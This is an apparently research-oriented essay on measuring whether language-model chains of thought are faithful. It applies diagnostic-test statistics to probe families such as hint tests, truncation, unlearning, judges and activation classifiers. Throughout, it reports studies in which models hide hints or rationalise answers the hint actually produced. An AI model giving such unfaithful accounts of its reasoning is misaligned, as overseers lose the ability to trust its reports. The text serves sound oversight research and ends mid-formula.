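# Estimating how faithful model explanations are when no reference standard exists

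## The problem: a property nobody can observe, and tests that err

Many language models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer, and most will also justify an answer afterwards if a user asks. Either kind of explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the answer. Researchers have built many probes, procedures that return a verdict or score on whether an explanation is faithful, but none is certain to be right. Medicine has the same problem with some diseases. Statisticians have developed ways to estimate how common such a disease is, and how often each test for it errs, without learning for certain who is ill. How far those methods carry over to model explanations depends on what faithfulness is and why it is hard to check.

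*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the problem. The researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River lies south of Salar de Arizaro. Its chain of thought placed the river in India and the salt flat in Argentina, noted that the two countries are in different hemispheres, and concluded No, which is correct. In a separate conversation, they asked whether Salar de Arizaro lies south of the Ajay River. The earlier reasoning implies that the answer is Yes, but the model answered No again. Its stated reason this time was that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense. Over 200 runs of each question, the model answered No 198 times to the first wording and 126 times to the reversed one.

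Each text looks like an ordinary argument when read alone. Together, they suggest that a tendency to answer No to questions phrased this way determined the answer, though neither text mentions it. This is not proof, because a change of wording might also change which facts the model recalls. Arcuschin and colleagues raise this alternative, but they also found that models' internal states partly encode the tendency before the reasoning text begins, which is evidence against it.

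### Faithful, convincing, correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation sounds to people. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may leave the judge worse off than no explanation, because it encourages the judge to trust reasoning the model never used.

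Usefulness doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions because they would learn to trust answers with nicer-looking highlights, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

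Faithfulness is also different from correctness. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When Claude is asked how it got the answer, its explanation describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The answer is right and the schoolbook method is valid, but the explanation is unfaithful because Claude used a different method. An explanation can also be faithful when the answer is wrong, if it accurately describes the bad reasoning that produced the answer.

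So a model's accuracy is a poor guide to its faithfulness. Arcuschin and colleagues counted how often models contradicted themselves on reversed questions like the one above. Two versions of Claude with broadly similar accuracy did so on 1.84% and 0.45% of question pairs.

### Why no reference standard exists

Measuring how often a test errs requires comparing its results with the truth. In medical statistics, the test being evaluated is called the index test, and the procedure whose results stand in for the truth is called the reference standard. A reference standard that never errs is called a gold standard.

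The obvious gold standard for faithfulness would be the model's computation itself. A developer can record every number the model calculates on the way to an answer, but the numbers are not labelled with reasons, and the tools for interpreting them give partial results. Anthropic reports that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that a person needs a few hours to make sense of the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of such methods, note more generally that an analysis may find one real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. This makes a partial trace a seriously flawed reference standard. It can sometimes show that an explanation is unfaithful, but it can hardly show that one is faithful, because a factor the explanation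 left out may be in the part nobody traced.

Newer tools that turn a model's internal states into readable text have the same problem. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method in which one copy of a model describes an internal state in words and a second copy tries to reconstruct the state from the description alone. The method treats an accurate reconstruction as a sign of a good description. Anthropic uses this indirect score because nobody knows what the state encodes, so there is nothing to check the description against. Some descriptions invent details about the input text, which a reader can catch by checking the text, but invented claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch. These tools are best treated as further probes with their own error rates.

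Jacovi and Goldberg reject on principle the idea of having experts read explanations and label them as faithful or not, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) provide experimental support in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They showed 80 people with university degrees the reasoning that two models had written on simple maths problems. For each of 50 marked sentences, participants had to pick, from four earlier sentences, the one whose removal would make the model write something different. They were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Spotting links between sentences is a narrower task than judging a whole explanation, and the answer key came from an intervention, deleting sentences and rerunning the model.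 Still, the result suggests that people cannot tell from the text alone how the model used it.

The remaining option is to alter the model's input or its reasoning and see how the answer changes. This method has a limit that more data won't remove. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a faithful mechanism and one in which the reasoning text merely accompanies the answer respond identically to a set of interventions, no detector using those responses can tell them apart. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the resulting state of the field, in which every measure of faithfulness is a proxy and different proxies rest on different assumptions.

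### A disease with the same difficulty

Melioidosis is an infection with the bacterium *Burkholderia pseudomallei*. The established test is culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from the patient's blood, urine, sputum or pus. If it grows, the patient almost certainly has the disease, but the patient may well have it even if nothing grows.

In *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*, Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues (2013) reanalysed results from 320 patients with suspected melioidosis at a hospital in northeast Thailand. Culture was positive in 37% of them. The researchers used a latent class model, which estimates how common a disease is and how accurate its tests are from the pattern of agreement among the tests. They estimated that about 60% of the patients had melioidosis, which would mean culture detected only about 62% of those with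 the disease.

Besides distorting the patient count, the error led earlier researchers to discard another test. They had judged the ELISA, an antibody test, by comparing it with culture, and it seemed to raise false alarms in more than a quarter of the patients without the disease. According to the latent class model, the ELISA correctly cleared about 95% of such patients. Most of its apparent false alarms came from patients whose disease culture had missed.

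These corrected figures are estimates that assume, among other things, that culture never gives a false positive. Evaluators of model explanations face a similar problem, but no faithfulness probe gives a result as trustworthy as a bacterium growing in a dish. Latent tuberculosis may be a closer match because it has no gold standard at all.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect test

Suppose that a model has written 1,000 explanations, of which 300 are unfaithful and 700 faithful. The true share of unfaithful ones, 30%, is the prevalence. A positive result means, as in medicine, that the test has found the trouble: the probe flags the explanation as unfaithful. (Many published studies count faithful explanations instead, so their figures need turning round.) Probe A, run on all 1,000, gives these counts:

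| | Truly unfaithful | Truly faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A flags | 240 | 70 | 310 |
| Probe A passes | 60 | 630 | 690 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly unfaithful explanations that the probe flags, here 240 of 300, or 80%. Specificity is the share of truly faithful ones that it passes, 630 of 700, or 90%. The Youden index, J, combines the two:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

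For probe A, J = 0.80 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.70. The probe flags 80% of unfaithful explanations and 10% of faithful ones, and J is the difference between those two rates. A probe with J = 0 flags both groups at the same rate, so its verdicts carry no information about faithfulness.

Sensitivity and specificity describe how often a test is right when we already know whether an explanation is faithful. A user who has only the test's verdict needs to know how likely that verdict is to be correct. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged explanations that are unfaithful, 240 of 310, or 77%. The negative predictive value is the share of passed explanations that are faithful, 630 of 690, or 91%.

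The other two probes in the example are weaker. Probe B has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%, and probe C has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful, flagged | 240 | 210 | 180 |
| Unfaithful, passed | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Faithful, flagged | 70 | 140 | 70 |
| Faithful, passed | 630 | 560 | 630 |
| Share flagged | 31% | 35% | 25% |
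| J | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Positive predictive value | 77% | 60% | 72% |
| Negative predictive value | 91% | 86% | 84% |

Probe A flags 31% of the explanations, close to the true 30%, but only by luck, because its 60 misses and 70 false alarms nearly cancel. Predictive values also change with prevalence, even when the probe's miss and false-alarm rates stay the same. If only 50 of the 1,000 explanations were unfaithful, probe A would flag 40 of them along with 95 faithful ones, and its positive predictive value would drop from 77% to 30%.

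All these figures are calculated from the two middle columns of the first table, which nobody knows in a real evaluation. The evaluator has only the right-hand column, 310 flagged and 690 passed, and has to estimate the figures from those counts.

### Who wants an estimate, and what for

Developers want an estimate of faithfulness before they release a model or rely on its reasoning text to catch misbehaviour. Anthropic has already used its natural language autoencoders in audits of two Claude models before release. Outside evaluators want to check what developers report, and a regulator may have to decide whether a safety argument can rely on chains of thought at all. Faithfulness also matters to downstream users. Barez, Wu and colleagues estimated in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the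 model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

These people do not all need the same figure. Some want to know what share of a model's explanations is unfaithful. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted hints towards wrong answers in multiple-choice questions and checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. In the cases where a hint had changed DeepSeek-R1's answer, about 25% of the chains were judged not to acknowledge it. The judge was another language model that Young prompted to read the chains, so the figure mixes real unfaithfulness with the judge's errors. Because it covers only cases where a hint changed the answer, it is also a poor guide to how often the same model is unfaithful in everyday use.

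Others want to compare models. Young's 12 models left between 10% and 60% of hints unacknowledged. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 failed to describe a cue's influence in 41% of cases, against 93% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. A ranking can be correct even if the probe errs a good deal, provided that its error rates are the same for every model. This assumption, called constant accuracy, can fail without any sign in the data. Suppose two models are both unfaithful 30% of the time, and a probe performs like probe A on one and like probe C on the other. It flags 31% and 25%, so the second model looks better even though the two are equally unfaithful. Even when the assumption holds, raw flag rates understate differences between models. A true gap of 20 percentage points shows up as 14 points with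 probe A and 10 with probe B.

The most demanding use is a verdict on a single explanation, which a doctor or a judge would want. Predictive value matters most here, and at 30% prevalence, nearly one in four of the explanations that probe A flags as unfaithful is actually faithful. Rerunning a probe should also give the same verdict, but often it doesn't. Mohammad and colleagues tested detectors on 14,996 chains of thought and traced over 80% of the instability in their verdicts to random variation between runs. Some methods cannot give a verdict on a single explanation at all. Arcuschin and colleagues, for example, flag a pair of questions when the answers across many runs fit no single stable rule, which doesn't show whether any particular chain was unfaithful.

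### Where the parallel is already in doubt

The two-by-two table only works if every explanation is either faithful or unfaithful. Mohammad and colleagues treat faithfulness this way, as a binary label on a chain of thought. Jacovi and Goldberg think this is a mistake, because an explanation only approximates the model's reasoning and so always loses something. For any explanation method, a strict enough examiner will find a case where it fails. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose.

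This objection raises a difficulty but is not fatal. Doctors diagnose high blood pressure by setting a cut-off on a continuous scale, and evaluators could do the same with faithfulness. They would have to choose the cut-off and state it, because moving it changes the prevalence and probably the sensitivity and specificity of every probe.

Rival definitions are the harder problem. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* requires a faithful chain of thought to reflect the model's decision process and also to reason soundly. Suppose a model picks option C because the prompt mentions a professor who favours C, and its chain of thought gives that as the only reason. The chain of thought accurately reports what produced the answer, but it could still be judged unfaithful because the reasoning is unsound. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) divides the concept differently. Its criteria include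 sufficiency, which holds if the reasoning text determines the answer, and necessity, which an evaluator can test only by altering the text and seeing whether the answer changes. A model that gets its answer straight from the question and then writes a flawless derivation can meet the sufficiency criterion but fail the necessity one.

Two probes built on those two criteria would disagree about that derivation without either being wrong. This cannot happen in quite the same way with melioidosis, because the patient either has the bacterium or doesn't, so when culture and the ELISA disagree, one of them is wrong. Any method that treats disagreement between faithfulness probes as a sign of error has to assume that the probes measure the same property.

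## How faithfulness probes work and how far they disagree

Most faithfulness probes belong to one of eight families, and each family has its own rule for when to flag an explanation as unfaithful.

### Planting a cause in the input

In a hint test like Young's in *Lie to Me*, the evaluator runs the model with and without a planted hint and keeps the cases where the answer switched to the hinted one. The result is positive if the chain of thought in such a case doesn't acknowledge the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) illustrates it with the question of whether 3! equals 3 or 6. Without a hint, the model in the example multiplies 1, 2 and 3 and picks 6. When the user suggests 3, the model writes that 3! = 3 and picks 3 without mentioning the suggestion.

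Chen and colleagues ran the best-known hint tests in 2025. According to Young's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that changed its answer and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%, so their flag rates were 75% and 61%. Both models date from early 2025. Such rates also depend heavily on which text the evaluator searches. In Young's own data on 12 newer and older models, a keyword search found an acknowledgement in the thinking text in about 87.5% of cases, but in the answer text in only about 28.6%.

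A hint test gives a false positive when it marks a chain as unfaithful for omitting a hint that didn't affect the answer, which can switch for other reasons, such as random variation between runs. It gives a false negative when a chain includes the hint but is wrong about the rest of the reasoning, because the test covers only the planted hint.

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) used ordinary words instead of suggestions. In its counterfactual test, a helper model inserts a word or two at various places in an input until the model being tested changes its answer. The test flags the explanation of the new answer as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the insertion. In one example, a model had to decide whether a description of a musician in a black suit supported or contradicted the sentence "A tall person in a suit", or did neither.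 It answered "neither". When the helper changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model correctly switched to "contradicted", but explained that a man is not a tall person.

The researchers concede that inserting a word may shift the model's focus to other parts of the input. The new answer would then not depend on the inserted word, so flagging the explanation for omitting it would be a mistake. The researchers think such cases are rare but didn't check. The opposite error occurs when an explanation repeats the whole input and so includes the word by accident.

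The flag rate also depends on how extensively the evaluator searches. For one model, the share of test inputs with a flagged explanation rose from 27% to 37% when the researchers tried random insertions as well as the helper's. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tries 20 insertions per input, all written by a prompted language model. Flag rates from studies with different search budgets aren't directly comparable.

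### Changing or erasing the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the model's reasoning rather than the question. In their truncation test, they cut a chain of thought after each sentence and had the model answer from what remained. In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One question stated that 30% of a population owned a television and that 24% of those owners had at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When the edited text said 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6% and settled for 4.67% from the answer options. That chain passes the test because the answer changed with the text. An unchanged answer would count as evidence of unfaithfulness, since it suggests that the model didn't need the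 reasoning.

In tests of a 2023 model, how often the chain of thought changed the answer varied widely by task. The rate was less than 10% on three sets of school science questions and more than 60% on algebra problems.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced whole chains with dots to test whether the extra computing time alone improved accuracy, and found that it didn't. Other researchers have since used truncation and dots to probe single explanations. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) counts all the reasoning after a given step as unfaithful if the answer stays the same when dots replace it. This rule is strict, because a closing sentence that merely restates the conclusion will nearly always fail.

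Easy questions produce false positives. A model that can answer without written reasoning will keep its answer however the text is altered, even if the text accurately describes how it got there. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning can be faithful even if the model settled on its conclusion before writing the reasoning. A false negative occurs when the model accepts a planted mistake and changes its answer, although the sentence that the mistake replaced did not affect the original answer.

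Deleting a sentence from a chain of thought leaves the knowledge in the model, which may work it out again. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes the model itself. It splits the chain into sentences and retrains a separate copy of the model for each one. The training objective lowers the probability of that sentence and penalises changes in the copy's predictions on sentences from other questions. Each copy then answers the original question without a chain of thought. If every copy still gives the original answer, the result is positive. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) uses the same training objective.

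Tutek and colleagues list three possible reasons for an unchanged answer: the retraining may have failed to erase the reasoning, the model may have had another valid route to the same answer, or the explanation may be unfaithful. Only in the third case has the test correctly detected unfaithfulness, so they treat the share of chains that pass as a lower bound on the share that are faithful. But some unfaithful chains may also pass. A whole chain passes if erasing just one of its sentences changes the answer, and erasing a sentence that states the answer can do this whether or not the model used the argument before it.

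The more thoroughly the researchers erased a step through retraining, the more often the answer changed, with an average correlation of 0.935. They read this as evidence that the chains are generally faithful. It also means that the flag rate depends on how strong the evaluator makes the retraining.

This probe and the added-mistake test give different results on the same questions. On a set of science questions, unlearning flagged 60% of the chains from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, while added mistakes flagged 84%. On a set of general-knowledge questions, unlearning flagged 78% of the chains from Microsoft's Phi-3, while added mistakes flagged 50%.

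### Predicting the answer and tracing the input

If an explanation gives the real reasons for an answer, an outsider should be able to predict the answer from it. In a simulatability test, the evaluator asks a person or another model to predict the original model's answer from the explanation. A wrong prediction counts as a positive result. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a similar test. A model answers the question from the explanation alone, and may reply "unknown". The prompts then call for an explanation edited as little as possible to support a different answer, and the model answers again from the edited version. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* measures how uncertain an outside model remains about the answer once it has the chain of thought.

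A short, truthful explanation can fail a simulatability test. If a model truthfully says only that it recalled a fact, the observer has little information for predicting its answer. A fluent rationalisation, however, passes easily. If a model answers 3 because the user suggested it, but explains that 3! = 3, anyone who reads the explanation can predict the answer.

Parcalabescu and Frank devised a measure, CC-SHAP, that ignores what the explanation means. It compares the parts of the input that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. The method hides random subsets of the input tokens (words or pieces of words) and records how the probability of the output changes. From these changes it calculates each token's average contribution, φ, known as its Shapley value. Dividing by the total size of all the contributions puts the answer and the explanation on the same scale:

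r_j = φ_j / Σ|φ_i|

When the output has several tokens, the method averages these shares over them. The score is the cosine similarity between the answer's shares and the explanation's. It is 1 when the two sets of shares are identical and can go down to −1. For example, if three input tokens have shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the answer but 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for the explanation, the score is 0.17 / 0.66, or about 0.26. A low score is a positive result, but the evaluator has to choose the cutoff.

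A faithful explanation might get a low score because its sentences need names and nouns from the question that didn't affect the answer. An unfaithful one might score high if it draws on the right parts of the input but misdescribes how the model used them. For example, Claude's claim that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 could well score high, since both the method it described and the one it actually used depend on those two numbers.

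Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, make a similar comparison within the chain of thought. They map which earlier steps logically support each later step, then measure how much the model's prediction of each step depends on what came before. Their unfaithfulness score is the share of that dependence that comes from outside that logical support.

### Judging the text and reading the activations

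A judge is a language model that the evaluator gives an explanation and asks a question about it, such as whether it acknowledges a hint. If the judge answers no, the result is positive. Most recent hint tests end with a judge. Other judges are used alone, like the GPT-4.1 judge in *Drop the Act* (2026), which scores chains of thought against a written description of faithfulness. A judge may miss an acknowledgement in unusual wording, which produces a false positive. It may also accept a convincing but untrue account, because it has only the text to go by.

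Activation classifiers use the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a question and a chain of thought. (Many researchers call these classifiers "probes", in a narrower sense.) Training them requires labelled examples. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) creates some of its examples by either having the model solve a problem step by step or giving it the correct answer and asking for convincing reasoning that leads there. The classifier, a simple statistical model, learns to distinguish the two conditions, and a score on the unfaithful side of the cut-off is a positive result.

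*Drop the Act* labels examples by forcing the model to answer partway through its reasoning, which shows when it had already settled on an answer. Its classifiers reach an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 on four kinds of task. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. These figures measure agreement with the labels from forced answering. Forced answering is a form of truncation test, so a classifier that matches those labels perfectly also reproduces the test's errors.

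*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives a better reason to examine a model's activations. The study removed news articles from prompts and found 107 cases in which the model's forecast moved but its written reasoning didn't. In 78.5% of them, an activation classifier's score moved in the same direction as the forecast. This shows that activations contain information missing from the text, but the classifier had learned to predict whether answers were correct, so the result doesn't show how well activations identify unfaithful explanations.

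*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that classifiers like these detect information in the activations whether or not the model uses it. A classifier could therefore flag a chain because the activations contain information about a hint that the model didn't use. It could also miss any kind of unfaithfulness that was absent from its training examples.

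### Several probes on the same models

Parcalabescu and Frank were the first to run many of these tests on the same models and data, using 11 models and five tasks with 100 examples each. For Llama 2 7B on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, counterfactual edits flagged 35% of explanations, added mistakes 42%, truncation 47% and hints 99%. Part of the gap arises because the counterfactual edits tested explanations written after the answer, while the other three tests used chains of thought, but the results of those three still range from 42% to 99%.

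GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, shows how such gaps can arise. On the same task, it passed every hint test and failed every truncation test. Its answers stayed the same whatever the researchers added or removed, which passes a test that adds a hint but fails one that cuts the reasoning short. The hint result also depends on the scoring, since Parcalabescu and Frank counted unchanged answers as passes, whereas Chen and colleagues excluded them.

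They conclude that all these tests, including their own, measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. They consider this consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

Scores based on the same intervention agree much better. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) scored each intervention in three ways, and every pair of scores correlated at 0.67 or higher. In a small comparison on one model and one set of logic questions, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) found that its intervention measure correlated at about 0.10 with tests that alter the text, 0.25 with unlearning and 0.30 with a measure based on internal circuits. The paper presents the low correlations as a sign that its measure captures something the others miss, but one would also expect them if some of the measures were mostly noise.

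*Faithfulness as Information Flow* reports a disagreement that is just as hard to settle. Four judges found that one model's chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and another's in 54.3%. A second measure, how much the answer changes when the model loses access to its reasoning, ranked the two models in the opposite order. The paper concludes that the second measure is unreliable, but this follows only if the judges are right.

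### Three classifiers, one set of chains

All these comparisons mix different interventions with different ways of scoring them. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, separates the two by changing only the final step of a hint test. The data come from *Lie to Me* and cover the same 12 models and 498 questions, each combined with five types of hint. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which a model had switched to the hinted answer and had three classifiers decide whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint:

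- A keyword search checks for 38 patterns of wording, such as a reference to what the professor suggested.
- A pipeline starts with the same search, then passes the chains without a match to three language models, which decide by majority vote.
- Claude Sonnet 4, working as an independent judge, decides whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

The keyword search rated 74.4% of the chains faithful, the pipeline 82.6% and Sonnet 69.7%. That makes the flag rates 25.6%, 17.4% and 30.3%, on identical text. The gap between the pipeline and Sonnet depends strongly on the type of hint:

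| Type of hint | Cases | Flagged by pipeline | Flagged by Sonnet | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (someone suggests the answer) | 2,034 | 2.7% | 46.1% | 56.5% | 0.06 |
| Consistency (the model supposedly gave this answer before) | 650 | 31.4% | 64.5% | 50.9% | 0.11 |
| Unethical (improperly obtained information) | 3,232 | 11.6% | 20.6% | 82.3% | 0.35 |
| Metadata (the answer appears in data attached to the question) | 1,531 | 39.6% | 30.1% | 70.7% | 0.36 |
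| Grader (information about how the answer will be marked) | 2,829 | 19.4% | 22.3% | 80.8% | 0.42 |

(The keyword search is missing from this table because Young's rates for it by hint type average about 82%, which doesn't fit the overall 74.4%.)

Cohen's kappa measures how far two classifiers agree beyond what chance would produce. If p_o is the share of cases on which they agree and p_e is the share expected if their verdicts were unrelated, then

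κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With sycophancy hints, the pipeline rated 97.3% of chains faithful and Sonnet rated 53.9% faithful. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would be "faithful" for 52.4% of chains and both "unfaithful" for 1.2%, so the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is about 0.537. The actual agreement was 0.565, so kappa is (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or about 0.06. This is "slight" agreement by the usual labels, and the kappa of 0.42 for grader hints is "moderate".

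On sycophancy hints, Sonnet and the pipeline disagreed almost entirely in one direction. Sonnet flagged 883 chains that the pipeline passed, while the pipeline flagged only 2 that Sonnet passed. Sonnet was applying a stricter standard, so the near-zero kappa does not mean that the verdicts are unrelated.

The choice of classifier also changes which models rank as most faithful. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 under the pipeline, with 98.9% of its chains rated faithful, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B, from the research institute AI2, goes from ninth to third. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.67, but with only 12 models the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90.

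### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Young attributes the disagreement to the classifiers detecting different things. The keyword search detects whether the chain mentions the hint, while Sonnet looks for signs that the answer depended on it. A typical chain includes the professor's suggestion of B, works through the chemistry, and also arrives at B. The keyword search counts this chain as faithful because it mentions the professor. Sonnet classifies it as unfaithful because the hint appears incidental to the stated reasoning.

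Young considers both readings defensible and attributes the gap to two meanings of faithfulness rather than to measurement error. For a chain like this one, though, Sonnet's reading seems closer to faithfulness in the sense of reporting what produced the answer. In every case in the data, the model gave a different answer without the hint. So a chain that presents the hinted answer as the result of independent analysis probably misdescribes how the model reached it, even though it mentions the professor.

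The two meanings can't explain all the disagreement either. If dependence is the stricter standard, a chain that meets it should also count as mentioning the hint. Yet Sonnet passed 722 chains that the pipeline had flagged, 297 of them with metadata hints. In one, the model wrote that option D best fitted the "expected format". Sonnet treated the phrase as an indirect reference to the metadata, which may be right or may read too much into it. In cases like this, at least one of the classifiers has probably simply made a mistake.

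### Can a chain be faithful without naming the hint?

Young's classifiers all assume that a faithful chain would acknowledge the hint in some way. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reject that assumption. A language model's computation is spread over a vast number of operations, and a chain of thought that compresses it into a few sentences has to leave something out. A missing hint may therefore show only that the explanation is incomplete. Training could lead to more omissions because, as Chua and Evans point out, it can penalise long responses.

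Zaman and Srivastava first confirmed the usual result on three small models, where hint tests flagged at least about 80% of the chains in every setting. They then applied two other probes to the flagged chains, one that replaces a chain's text with dots and one that unlearns its steps. For Llama 3.2 3B, the unlearning probe passed at least half of the chains it could assess, for every task and type of hint. Their judge caught only 31% of the acknowledgements of the hint that they found by hand, but the pattern held when they kept only chains without any words from the hint.

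Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 chains per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k chains would name the hint. With a hint from a professor, this chance came close to 90% at k = 16 for Google's Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. They take the increase as evidence that the models often could report the hint but left it out. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if each chain had an independent 10% chance of naming the hint, at least one of 16 would do so 81% of the time, even though 90% of chains would not mention it. They reply that this wouldn't explain why the chance barely rose with k on these models when the hint was in metadata or a visual pattern. But it would also barely rise if each chain's chance of naming the hint were close to zero.

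Their strongest evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which splits the hint's effect in two. With p as the probability of the hinted answer,

direct effect = p(hinted prompt, original chain) − p(original prompt, original chain)

indirect effect = p(original prompt, hinted chain) − p(original prompt, original chain)

The "hinted chain" is the reasoning text that the model wrote after seeing the hint, though the text never mentions the hint. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three tasks. The reasoning text influenced the answer even after the researchers removed the hint from the prompt, so it wasn't just added to an answer the model had already chosen.

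This shows that the chain helped to produce the answer, but not that the chain is an accurate account of what produced it. In some of the paper's own examples, the hinted chain introduces a false statement or stretches the meaning of a word to reach the suggested option. One chain treats an electrical path as a physical path that must stay clear of obstacles. The model may well have used that argument, but it made the argument because of the hint, which a reader couldn't tell from the chain.

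Whether a flag from a hint test is a false positive therefore depends on what the evaluator means by faithful. Most of these flags are correct if the chain must disclose any influence that decided the answer, but many are wrong if the stated reasoning only has to have taken part in producing the answer. The exact number of wrong flags is unknown. With the professor hint on one set of science questions, the hint test flagged 158 of Llama 3.2 3B's chains. Unlearning could assess 83 of them and passed 54. If all 54 passes were right, at least a third of the 158 flags would be false. But since one influential sentence is enough for a pass, some of the 54 may be errors by the unlearning probe. The share of false flags also varies between models. For Gemma on a set of general-knowledge questions, neither unlearning nor the dots passed any of the 83 flagged chains. Zaman and Srivastava claim only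 that failing to mention the hint is not enough to prove a chain unfaithful, not that all chains are faithful.

### What each probe observes

Some probes use less information about the model's inner workings than their descriptions suggest. CC-SHAP uses only the model's output probabilities. Unlearning changes the model's weights, but its results are based on the altered copies' answers. Activation classifiers are the only one of the eight families whose results are based on the model's internal computation.

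| Family | Text of the explanation | Behaviour under intervention | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint tests | Whether it acknowledges the hint | Whether the answer switches to the hinted one | – |
| Counterfactual edits of the input | Whether it mentions the inserted words | Whether the answer changes after the insertion | – |
| Editing or truncating the reasoning | – | Whether the answer changes with the altered reasoning | – |
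| Simulatability | Whether an outsider can predict the answer from it | – | – |
| Comparing input attributions (CC-SHAP) | – | How output probabilities change when parts of the input are hidden | – |
| Unlearning reasoning steps | – | Whether the answer changes after retraining against a step | – |
| Judges | Whether it meets the standard in the prompt | – | – |
| Activation classifiers | – | – | Patterns in the model's activations |

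## What an imperfect reference standard does to an accuracy estimate

The usual way to measure a new test's error rate is to compare its results with those of an established test. Suppose an evaluator does this for probe A from the earlier example, using probe B as the reference standard. Both probes run on the same 1,000 explanations, of which 300 are unfaithful, but the evaluator doesn't know which.

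### When the two tests err independently

Assume for now that among the unfaithful explanations, B is no more likely to miss the ones that A missed, and that among the faithful ones, a false alarm by A says nothing about whether B raises one too. Statisticians call this conditional independence. It lets us multiply the rates. Both probes flag 300 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 168 unfaithful explanations and 700 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 14 faithful ones, so the evaluator sees 182 cases in which both flag. The other cells follow in the same way:

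| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 182 (168 unfaithful, 14 faithful) | 128 (72 unfaithful, 56 faithful) | 310 |
| A passes | 168 (42 unfaithful, 126 faithful) | 522 (18 unfaithful, 504 faithful) | 690 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

The evaluator, who can't see the figures in brackets, treats the 350 explanations that B flagged as the unfaithful ones. A flagged 182 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 52%, when it is really 80%. A passed 522 of the 650 that B passed, so its specificity appears to be 80% instead of 90%.

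With p for prevalence, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, the general formulas are

apparent Se_A = [p·Se_A·Se_B + (1 − p)(1 − Sp_A)(1 − Sp_B)] / [p·Se_B + (1 − p)(1 − Sp_B)]

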